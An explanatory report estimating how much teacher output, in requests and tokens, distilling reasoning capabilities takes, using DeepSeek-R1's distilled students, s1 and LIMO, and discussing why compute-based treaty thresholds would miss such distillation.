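# How much teacher output it takes to distill frontier AI capabilities

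## What distillation is and how to count the teacher's output

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, distills its Gemini Flash models from its larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academic researchers also distill from commercial models, and the companies mostly regard that as legitimate. They object when a developer violates a competitor's terms of service by distilling from its model to compete with it. Several American companies reported such campaigns in 2026.

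The teacher output such a project needs is counted in requests and in tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

### The stages of training

A language model gets its general knowledge in pre-training, by learning to predict the next token across an enormous corpus that includes much of the public internet. Post-training then refines the model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, highlights two post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gives the model high-quality example answers, which it learns to predict token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers to hard problems and receives a reward for the good ones, which makes successful strategies more likely. In a distillation project, the base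 model is the student before distillation, already trained on a large general corpus.

SFT can train a student entirely on text that a teacher wrote, whereas in RL the student has to produce the attempts itself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in his Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generation takes most of the compute in RL and that another model's generations can't replace the student's own. A teacher can still grade the student's answers during RL, which takes requests to the teacher but adds no example answers to the training data.

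Many recent models write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the final answer. The trace is often much longer than the answer, and a student learns more from it. Closed providers usually hide the trace or show only a summary. According to CNAS, many American developers hide their models' reasoning because others could train on it, and Interconnects gives the same likely motive for Google's switch from showing Gemini's traces to hiding them. Anyone who runs a model with openly published weights can see its traces.

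### From probabilities to sampled text

The word "distillation" had a narrower meaning at first. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked on image and speech recognition, where a model assigns a probability to every possible label. Shown a picture of a BMW, a good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Ratios like that hold information about how the classifier generalizes, and the bare label "BMW" throws it away. So Hinton and his co-authors trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they named soft targets. To make the small probabilities count for more, they flattened the distribution with a temperature T:

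q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the model's raw score, or logit, for label i. At T = 1 the formula gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T spreads them more evenly.

Training a small network to also match a big network's soft targets cut its errors on a standard test of handwritten digits from 146 to 74. The big network made 67. In another experiment, the researchers removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

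A language model also produces a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary at every position in a text. Training the student to match that distribution at each position is a direct extension of the 2015 method. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) the student's, the student minimizes −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over the vocabulary. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush proposed a simpler method for machine translation. They trained a teacher, ran it over the training inputs, and trained the student on the teacher's output with the ordinary next-token objective. The loss at each position then reduces to −log q(v*), where v* is the token the teacher generated. Matching probabilities is usually called "soft" distillation and training on output text "hard" distillation, according to *KD4MT* (2026), a recent survey.

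Distillation from a closed model is nearly always of the hard kind. Matching the teacher's probabilities requires its logits, but customers reach a closed model through an API that takes in a prompt and returns text. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on training a specialist model for statistics, describes access to logits as often infeasible when the teacher is a closed API, and its developers used the teacher's text instead. According to Interconnects, distillation in the technical sense is impossible through these APIs because they do not expose the right information, and what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data.

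Hinton and colleagues argued that soft targets carry much more information per example than hard ones, so the student can often learn from much less data. A state that works from API text loses this advantage. It is hard to say how much more data it would need, because a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens contains far more information than a single image label, which makes the digit experiments a poor guide.

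### Kept set, teacher volume and provider traffic

Discussions of distillation often conflate three quantities that can differ by a factor of ten or more. The kept set is the examples the student finally trains on. The teacher volume is everything the teacher generated for the project, including discarded responses. Provider traffic is the part of this activity that passes through one company's systems.

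Most of the gap between what the teacher generates and what the developer keeps comes from rejection sampling. The developer asks the teacher for many answers, checks each one (for example, against a known solution or by running the code it contains), and keeps the good ones. The yield is the share of responses kept. It depends on both the teacher's skill and how selective the developer is. For example, if a teacher's answers are correct half the time, a developer who keeps every correct answer has a yield of 0.5. With the same teacher and problems, a developer who samples eight answers per problem and keeps only the best one has a yield of at most 0.125.

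With K kept examples, an average of L output tokens per response and a yield of y:

requests = K / y

teacher tokens = K × L / y

If a project keeps K = 100,000 responses of L = 10,000 tokens each at a yield of y = 0.5, it needs 200,000 requests and 2 billion teacher tokens, although the student trains on only 1 billion. At a yield of 0.1, the same dataset would require 1 million requests and 10 billion teacher tokens. Readers therefore can't calculate the teacher's total output from a paper that reports the size of its dataset but not its yield.

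L is an average over all responses, but researchers can usually measure only the ones they kept. If the rejected answers in the example averaged 15,000 tokens and the kept ones averaged 10,000, the teacher volume would be 2.5 billion tokens instead of 2 billion.

For agent tasks, the count also depends on the number of exchanges per task. A model works on such a task through a series of actions, and each step is usually a separate exchange, meaning one request and its response. The full record of the task is a trajectory. With E exchanges per trajectory, K kept trajectories and L output tokens per exchange, the number of requests is K × E / y and the number of teacher tokens is K × E × L / y. At a yield of 0.5, keeping 10,000 trajectories of 40 exchanges each takes 800,000 requests, four times as many as were needed for the 100,000 single answers above.

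The traffic a provider sees can be much smaller than the teacher volume. Cloud companies also serve the leading models, and CNAS notes that when a project spreads its requests over several hosts, each host sees only a fragment. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models. When the teacher is an open-weight model running on the state's own chips, no provider sees any traffic.

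The teacher's actual output can also far exceed the volume in these formulas. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as a data engine for post-training that supplies answers to instructions, preference data, and verification for RL. Developers also use strong models to clean existing data, and Lambert thinks most distillation is unglamorous work of this kind, which uses many teacher tokens to produce a few good training tokens. A formula that starts from K misses such work. Hidden reasoning widens the gap because the provider generates, and can count, tokens that the customer never receives. Providers report campaigns in exchanges, so any token figure for a campaign depends on a guess about the length of an exchange. Lambert guessed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

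### Why a treaty monitor would ask

Governments that wanted to limit AI development by treaty would have to verify compliance, and the published proposals do so mainly by tracking chips and the computation run on them. This method is poorly suited to detecting distillation because training the student takes so little computation.

The usual approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to compute the correction. For a student with 32 billion parameters and a kept set of 8 billion tokens (for example, 800,000 responses of 10,000 tokens each), one pass over the set takes 6 × 32 billion × 8 billion, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP). Yield doesn't affect this figure, because the student isn't trained on rejected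 responses.

The strictest published limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the development of superintelligence halted. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets three thresholds. The last column below, calculated from the formula, gives the number of tokens, over all passes, that a 32-billion-parameter student could train on before reaching each threshold.

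| Threshold in the draft | FLOP | What happens above it | Tokens for a 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10²² | Advance report, inspectors' approval | 52 billion |
| Strict, post-training | 10²³ | Prohibition | 520 billion |
| Strict, all training | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | 5.2 trillion |

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it treats all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. A student's SFT on teacher text therefore counts as a training run, wherever the text came from. But a single pass in the example uses only about 15 percent of the monitored threshold, and even five passes, at 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, stay under it. Parties may train below the threshold without oversight or approval. For a run above it, a party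 would have to hand over all its training code and give inspectors access to its training data, where they might well recognize a teacher's output.

With the same 8 billion tokens, training a student of more than about 208 billion parameters would cross the monitored threshold in one pass. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the parameters in use count toward that figure. The run would still be far below the level at which post-training is prohibited.

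The example pass also needs little hardware. The draft treaty allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, which are Nvidia data-center chips, outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that it would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days under optimistic but realistic assumptions. At that rate, a state could run the example pass on unmonitored chips in about 27 hours.

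Other proposals would cover even less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Four set compute thresholds, and the three besides MIRI's prohibit training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Only MIRI's sets a numerical threshold for post-training, though another proposal would require a license for modifications of any size that increase a model's capabilities.

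Lower thresholds, the apparent remedy, would be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Scher and his co-authors already expect their 16-chip limit to be hard to police. MIRI also wanted the monitored threshold to be high enough that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident.

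One could instead change what counts as training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, records disagreement over whether thresholds should include anything beyond pre-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation and synthetic data generation among the uses of compute that existing metrics miss. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) uses the term "distillation loophole" for cases where a developer trains efficiently on a teacher's outputs and leaves the teacher's own training out of the accounts. Counting the teacher's training compute would put many students over the limit at once. But an inspector would first have to learn that there was a teacher, which can't be determined by counting the student's chips.

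*Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), a study of machine translation, finds that generating the teacher's text can account for most of the compute used in distillation. Generation takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP. A teacher with 100 billion parameters that writes 16 billion tokens, enough for the kept set of 8 billion at a yield of 0.5, therefore uses about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, twice as much as the student's pass. If the teacher is closed, this computation happens in the provider's data center and looks like serving an existing model to a customer, which MIRI's draft permits. A monitor is then most likely to find evidence of the project in the provider's records of requests and tokens. The commentary on the draft does raise the possibility of barring states outside the treaty from using models through APIs.

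### The base model as a condition

All estimates of teacher volume, here and for the published cases, assume that the student starts from a strong base model, which distillation at these volumes does not produce. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2,600 times the compute of the example pass.

Descriptions of distillation often leave unclear how much the teacher's output contributes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, defines distillation as a process in which a second model learns to "replicate the knowledge and capabilities" of the original. Toner's account is more careful, and more accurate for the volumes at issue here. In that account, distillation works only as part of a larger training pipeline, where it lets a developer speed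 up or skip certain phases, and it cannot copy a whole model. If the base model already has most of a skill, as seems to be the case when about a thousand examples are enough, the teacher's text may do little more than bring it out. A weaker base model would need more teacher output for the same result, or might not reach it with any amount a state could plausibly collect.

Most states can easily meet the condition. MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. The draft treaty aims only to prevent large modifications to those models, on the premise that nobody can stop people from using them. A given volume of teacher text may not improve such a model. Interconnects reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, so the volume a competent team needs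 may include outputs used to test whether a teacher helps.

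## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and their 800,000 examples

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller student models in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained all six students on about 800,000 examples, which they describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), followed in *Nature* that September. This is a good first case for estimating teacher volume because the researchers give the exact number of examples they kept and their average length. They don't give the yield, so readers have to infer how much text the teacher generated in total.

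### How DeepSeek made the examples

DeepSeek built the 800,000 examples to train R1 itself, then reused them to train the distilled models. R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. After some initial SFT, the researchers ran RL on problems with checkable answers. The resulting checkpoint, Dev2, generated the reasoning examples. The researchers then trained V3-Base afresh on these and a batch of general examples to produce Dev3, and a second round of RL turned Dev3 into R1. Guo and colleagues describe the distilled models' data as generated with R1, but strictly speaking the teacher was an earlier and slightly weaker model.

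To produce the reasoning examples, the researchers used rejection sampling, generating several answers per problem and keeping only the correct ones. They could check many answers by rule. For the others, they used DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model, to judge the answer against a reference solution. They also removed reasoning traces that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the checkpoint's output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read.

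The general examples cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. The researchers reused parts of DeepSeek-V3's SFT data and added software-engineering tasks such as program repair. For some tasks, they prompted V3 to write out its reasoning before answering.

In the table below, the last column multiplies DeepSeek's counts by its averages.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Total tokens |
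|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2.41 billion |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1.57 billion |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 4,929 | 0.05 billion |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.03 billion |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 0.25 billion |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.31 billion |

The general examples make up 22 percent of the set but only 6 percent of its tokens. The other 626,933 examples average about 6,470 tokens each, and nearly all are math or code.

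### The six students and their scores

DeepSeek trained every student with two to three passes of SFT over the whole set. By the formula in the background section, three passes take about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the largest student, which has 70 billion parameters. That is a little over half the monitored threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

Four students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama models. The two smallest Qwen models had already had extra training in mathematics, and the larger Llama model had been tuned to follow instructions.

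The next table gives scores on four benchmarks. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for high-school students, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 generally easier math problems. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, and the scores here cover those from August 2024 to January 2025. Each score is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over repeated attempts at every question.

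| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
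| Llama student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Dev2, which wrote the reasoning examples | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Dev3, trained on the same set | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The fairest comparison for the students is with Dev2, which generated the reasoning text they were trained on. The 32B Qwen student scores within 1.4 points of Dev2 on AIME and about matches it on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, with an estimated rating of 1691 to Dev2's 1687. On GPQA Diamond, however, the student trails by 8.6 points. GPQA tests knowledge of science as well as reasoning, and the training set contains only about 10,000 science questions. The 70B Llama student does better than the 32B Qwen student on GPQA but worse on AIME. One would expect this pattern if the knowledge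 comes mostly from the base model and the teacher's text mostly teaches a way of working through problems, but two students from different model families are weak evidence.

The same teacher output can produce very different results depending on the base model. Dev3 learned from the same 804,745 examples as the students but started from a much larger base model. It scored 78.1 on AIME, while the smallest student scored 28.9.

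It is harder to say how much each student gained. Guo and colleagues write that the students surpass the instruction-tuned versions of the models they started from, but their table of results instead compares them with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two non-reasoning models from 2024. Even the 1.5B student beat both on AIME, where they scored 9.3 and 16.0, but it lost to both on GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

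Some of the scores may also reflect familiarity with the test questions. DeepSeek removed training text that overlapped with the benchmarks, but it concedes that this method can't catch paraphrases, and it had no control over the data Alibaba and Meta used to train their base models. Memorization probably isn't the main explanation for the teacher's results, since R1 solved 75 percent of the problems on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training.

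All these scores date from early 2025. Open projects such as OpenThoughts3 and Olmo 3 have since trained newer models of similar size. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the R1 family as an example of supervised distillation alongside RL post-training.

### Distillation compared with RL on a 32B model

A state would have little reason to collect a teacher's output if a small model could reach the same scores through its own RL. Guo and colleagues tested whether one could, using Qwen2.5-32B, the base of their 32B distilled student. They trained it with RL on math, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or more than 5 million answers in total. They compared the resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with the distilled student and with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model of the same size from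 the Qwen team.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (RL only) | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled 32B student (SFT only) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled student scored higher on every benchmark, with a lead of more than 25 points on AIME. The researchers concluded that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, whereas large-scale RL on the smaller model takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. They added that going beyond the current limits of intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

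The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, training R1-Zero, R1's RL-only predecessor, took 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 data-center chips, and training R1 took another 41,000. This is a serious omission if the aim is to measure all the compute that distillation requires. But a state with access to someone else's teacher doesn't have to do that training, so the result applies well to the question here.

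This evidence comes from one RL run with one recipe, and small models seem to vary in how they respond to RL. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on a 7B model and a 16B model didn't meaningfully improve AIME scores. But after about 10,000 RL updates, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The researchers also didn't compare distillation followed by RL with either method alone.

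A treaty monitor who tracks computation is more likely to notice reinforcement learning (RL) than distillation. DeepSeek gives no average answer length for the 32B RL run, but if the answers averaged 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would take roughly 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, close to MIRI's monitored threshold. The distilled student needed about 0.2 × 10²² FLOP and performed much better.

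### Teacher tokens and requests

The kept set alone amounts to 804,745 responses and 4.31 billion tokens. (DeepSeek doesn't say whether its averages include the question, but the math questions it used for RL averaged only 122 tokens, so this hardly matters.) The total volume depends on the yield y of the rejection sampling, which applied only to the reasoning examples. If the general examples took one request each, the formulas from the background section give:

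requests = 626,933 / y + 177,812

teacher tokens = 4.06 billion / y + 0.25 billion

| Yield of reasoning examples | Requests | Teacher tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 million | 4.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1.4 million | 8.4 billion |
| 0.25 | 2.7 million | 16.5 billion |
| 0.1 | 6.4 million | 40.8 billion |

In the paper's tests, Dev2 correctly answered 63.5 percent of LiveCodeBench problems, 74.0 percent of AIME 2024 problems and 95.9 percent of MATH-500 problems. If the training problems were about as hard, and DeepSeek kept every correct and readable answer, the yield was probably somewhat more than half.

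It would be much lower if DeepSeek kept only one correct answer per problem, but that seems unlikely, at least for math. The RL stage used about 26,000 math problems, and the finished set has 395,285 math examples, or about 15 for each of those problems. DeepSeek did add more problems at this stage, but it would have needed about 15 times as many to end up with one example per problem.

The computing bill provides a second, rougher check on the yield. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 H800 hours, or $10,000 at its assumed rental price, on creating its SFT data. At a yield of 0.5, each chip would have had to generate about 470 tokens per second. At 0.1, it would have had to generate about 2,300, which would be fast for a model of this size, and at 0.01, over 22,000, which isn't credible.

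A yield of about one half therefore looks like the best guess, which puts the project at about 1.4 million requests and 8.4 billion tokens. The token figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes rejected answers were as long as kept ones. On competition problems, the final R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens for easy questions and more than 18,000 for the hardest, and a model fails more often on hard questions. If the rejected answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the total would rise to about 10.6 billion.

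The request figure leaves out calls to DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. DeepSeek used V3 to judge only some of the data, but judging every reasoning answer would have taken another 1.25 million requests with short replies. Most of the tokens in the estimate are reasoning traces, which a closed provider would usually hide.

### Why 800,000 is not a minimum

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most surprised by the paper's finding that converting other models into reasoners took only about 800,000 samples (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experiment shows that this number was enough to reach DeepSeek's scores but not that it was necessary, and there are good reasons to think fewer would have worked.

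DeepSeek had little reason to make the set smaller. It owned the teacher, and data creation accounted for only $10,000 of the $294,000 it reports for R1-Zero, R1 and the data together. Halving the set would have saved perhaps $5,000. The set had to turn a 671-billion-parameter base model into a general assistant, so it includes role-playing and creative writing. DeepSeek did not choose its size with the students in mind. A state that wanted only reasoning could leave out the general examples, but this would reduce the number of tokens by just 6 percent.

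DeepSeek trained all six students on the same 800,000 examples and published no results for smaller sets. The paper therefore shows how performance varies with student size but not with the amount of data, and readers can't tell whether the last 700,000 examples added 20 points on AIME or none. DeepSeek released the students' weights but only a sample of its data, so outsiders who wanted to test smaller sets had to generate their own traces, and some got strong results with about a thousand.

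However, the same amount of text could produce students with higher scores. DeepSeek stopped after SFT and says that adding RL could substantially improve the students. It did run RL on the 7B student, but in a side experiment designed to study language mixing. A state that followed SFT with its own RL might match the published scores using less teacher output but more computation.

The results also cover a narrow range of skills. Nearly all the examples pair one question with one answer, and the benchmarks have the same format, so the results don't show how much teacher output a student would need to learn to work as an agent over many steps.

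Finally, the count of 800,000 may leave out teacher output that the students' base models had already been trained on, which could have given them a head start. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pre-train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't include them on purpose. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek also denied that R1's success depended on training on its rivals' output. For the 7B RL experiment, the researchers chose a base model from August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, to be sure that it had never seen reasoning traces of that kind. They could not be as sure about newer base models.

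## s1, LIMO and sets of about a thousand examples

Within three weeks of R1's release, two academic teams reported strong math scores from training on about a thousand examples. A thousand is only the number of examples they kept, so these results don't show that distillation needs very little teacher output. In s1, the better documented of the two projects, the teacher answered 59 questions for every one the researchers kept.

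### How s1 chose its examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to produce a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. A little over half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of math problems from websites. The rest came from math competitions, science olympiads, standardized tests such as the SAT, and Stanford's qualifying exams for statistics PhD students.

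They then sent the whole pool to Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model whose API still returned reasoning traces at the time. They stored one trace and one answer per question before selecting from the pool.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Initial pool | 59,029 |
| Drop questions that ran into API errors | 54,116 |
| Drop badly formatted questions | 51,581 |
| Drop questions that either of two Qwen models could solve | 24,496 |
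| Sample across subjects | 1,000 |

For the difficulty filter, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the future student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, attempted the questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their attempts with reference solutions. Claude also sorted the questions into subjects such as geometry and quantum theory. The researchers first took 384 of the thousand questions directly from sources they trusted. To choose the rest, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, favoring questions with long Gemini traces on the assumption that harder problems take more thinking.

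Muennighoff and colleagues didn't require correct answers, and a later version of Claude judged only 53.6 percent of the kept answers to be right. They accepted this because they wanted to capture the reasoning process more than the solutions.

Five passes of SFT over the set's 4.7 million tokens took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula, or 1/2,200 of the threshold for monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty.

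### What the selection cost in teacher output

The pool took roughly 59,000 requests to Gemini, whose traces averaged about 3,600 tokens, for a total of roughly 212 million thinking tokens plus the final answers. The pool therefore took 59 requests for each example kept, and about 45 times as many tokens as the kept set contains. The token ratio is lower because the researchers preferred long traces, so the discarded responses were shorter. These totals are approximate because API errors affected nearly 5,000 of the questions.

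Claude may have received more requests than Gemini. Grading two attempts on each of 51,581 questions would take about 103,000 requests, and sorting the remaining 24,496 questions into subjects would take another 24,496. The student was not trained on any of Claude's output, and most of the replies were probably short. A provider that searched its records for long reasoning traces would miss these requests.

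Most of the 59-fold overhead came from collecting Gemini's answers before choosing the questions. The difficulty filter relied on the Qwen models and Claude. Gemini's answers mattered only for the trace lengths and for a check on some of the 384 trusted examples. A week after releasing s1, the researchers produced s1.1 by having R1 answer the thousand questions they had already chosen, which took about a thousand requests.

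### Scores beside DeepSeek's 32B student

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the base model DeepSeek used for its 32B student. Muennighoff and colleagues also introduced budget forcing, a way to control how long a model thinks at test time. To shorten the thinking, they insert the marker that ends the trace, which forces the model to answer. To lengthen it, they suppress that marker and append "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. In their example, the student counts two r's in "raspberry", continues after "Wait", and finds the third. Gains level off after about six repetitions, and too many can trap the model in a loop.

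*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) separates the recipe into three components: fine-tuning on long traces, capping the length and extending it. Only the fine-tuning uses teacher output.

The next table also includes LIMO, the other early project. The scores come from Muennighoff and colleagues, who took some from other reports.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
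|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | not given | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, "Wait" four times | 1,000 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.3 | 44.6 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 | 58.3 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

By these figures, s1.1 matches a student trained on 800 times as many examples. But DeepSeek reported 72.6 for that student on AIME 2024, and Muennighoff and colleagues use that number in their main comparison. The two scores for the same model differ by 14 points, which is more than most of the differences in the table. AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a single run scoring near 50 has a standard error of about 9 points. The s1 scores come from single runs, and the researchers found that scores could change noticeably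 between runs even with identical settings.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make a fairer comparison in *Beyond Scaling Law*, a paper from the Chinese telecom companies ZTE and China Mobile. They collected answers to the s1 questions from two open-weight teachers, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each teacher's 1,000 traces. They also tried Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model outside the Qwen family. Each AIME score is an average over 16 runs.

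| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.5 | 10.0 | 81.0 | 48.5 |
| with 1,000 R1 traces | 57.1 | 46.9 | 93.2 | 62.6 |
| with 1,000 QwQ traces | 67.5 | 61.0 | 92.8 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 65.6 | 53.5 | 89.8 | 62.1 |
| phi-4 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 79.6 | 51.0 |
| with 1,000 R1 traces | 42.9 | 32.9 | 88.4 | 62.5 |
| with 1,000 QwQ traces | 50.6 | 41.7 | 90.0 | 58.6 |

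With R1 as the teacher, a thousand examples brought the Qwen student within 9 points of DeepSeek's student on AIME 2024 and within 7 on AIME 2025. Measured from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, that is more than four-fifths of the gain from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek's student started from the base model. Still, most of DeepSeek's examples seem to have added little to these math scores. Muennighoff and colleagues had left open whether a thousand examples could match DeepSeek's student, and the QwQ traces did so with a different teacher.

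### Which questions and which teacher

Muennighoff and colleagues tested their selection by training on other subsets of the same pool. Students trained on a random thousand examples, the thousand longest traces or a thousand examples chosen only for diversity scored lower on AIME 2024, by around 30 percent on average. This almost certainly means 30 percent of the score, since losing 30 points from 50.0 would put these students below the model they started from. The loss would then be about 15 points, or four to five questions. A random thousand would have needed only a thousand requests to Gemini, so the other 58,000 requests improved the score by roughly 15 points on a noisy test.

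Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over the selected thousand. This is good evidence that easy and repetitive examples contribute little, since the full pool included many questions the student could already answer. It is much weaker evidence that a thousand examples are enough in general, because the experiment didn't compare a thousand hard questions with ten thousand equally hard ones, and a 30-question test is too small to detect a gain of a few points.

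The length of the examples also matters. When the researchers cut training sequences off at 4,096 tokens, the student scored 30.0 on AIME 2024 instead of 50.0. The number of examples was the same, but 74 percent were truncated and so no longer showed how the trace ended and led to an answer. Once the traces are complete, extra length seems to matter less. Wu and colleagues compared training on the longest and the shortest of several QwQ responses to each question, which averaged about 13,900 and 8,200 tokens, and found almost no difference on either AIME.

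Changing the teacher had a much larger effect. With the same questions and training procedure, replacing Gemini's traces with R1's raised the AIME 2025 score from 26.7 to 50.0. The model card on the project's Hugging Face page, simplescaling, reports a larger gain on the first of the two AIME 2025 papers, from 26.7 to 60.0, but the difference is only five questions. s1.1 used the same number of requests but probably more tokens. R1's answers to these questions averaged 9,877 tokens in the Wu experiments, about twice the average in the original set. R1 was also right more often, on 63.0 percent of the questions. It is therefore unclear whether the student benefited from better reasoning, longer reasoning or a style it could more easily imitate.

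A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7, which produced a worse student than R1 did, though they give no scores. Wu and colleagues compared four teachers and got the best results from QwQ-32B, even though the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scores higher on math tests. They suggest that QwQ's text is more predictable from one token to the next and so easier to learn from. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying predictability alone.

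A team can't tell from benchmark scores which teacher will work best, so it has to try several. Testing four teachers on a thousand questions takes 4,000 requests, and three-quarters of the responses will go unused.

### LIMO and the search for hard problems

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 examples. In the paper's own evaluation, the model's score rose from 16.5 to 57.1 on AIME 2024 and from 79.4 to 94.8 on MATH-500. The same model trained on OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of 114,000 R1 responses, scored 50.2 on AIME and 80.6 on MATH-500. Training it instead on 100,000 NuminaMATH problems, which have much shorter worked solutions, lowered its AIME score from 16.5 to 6.5.

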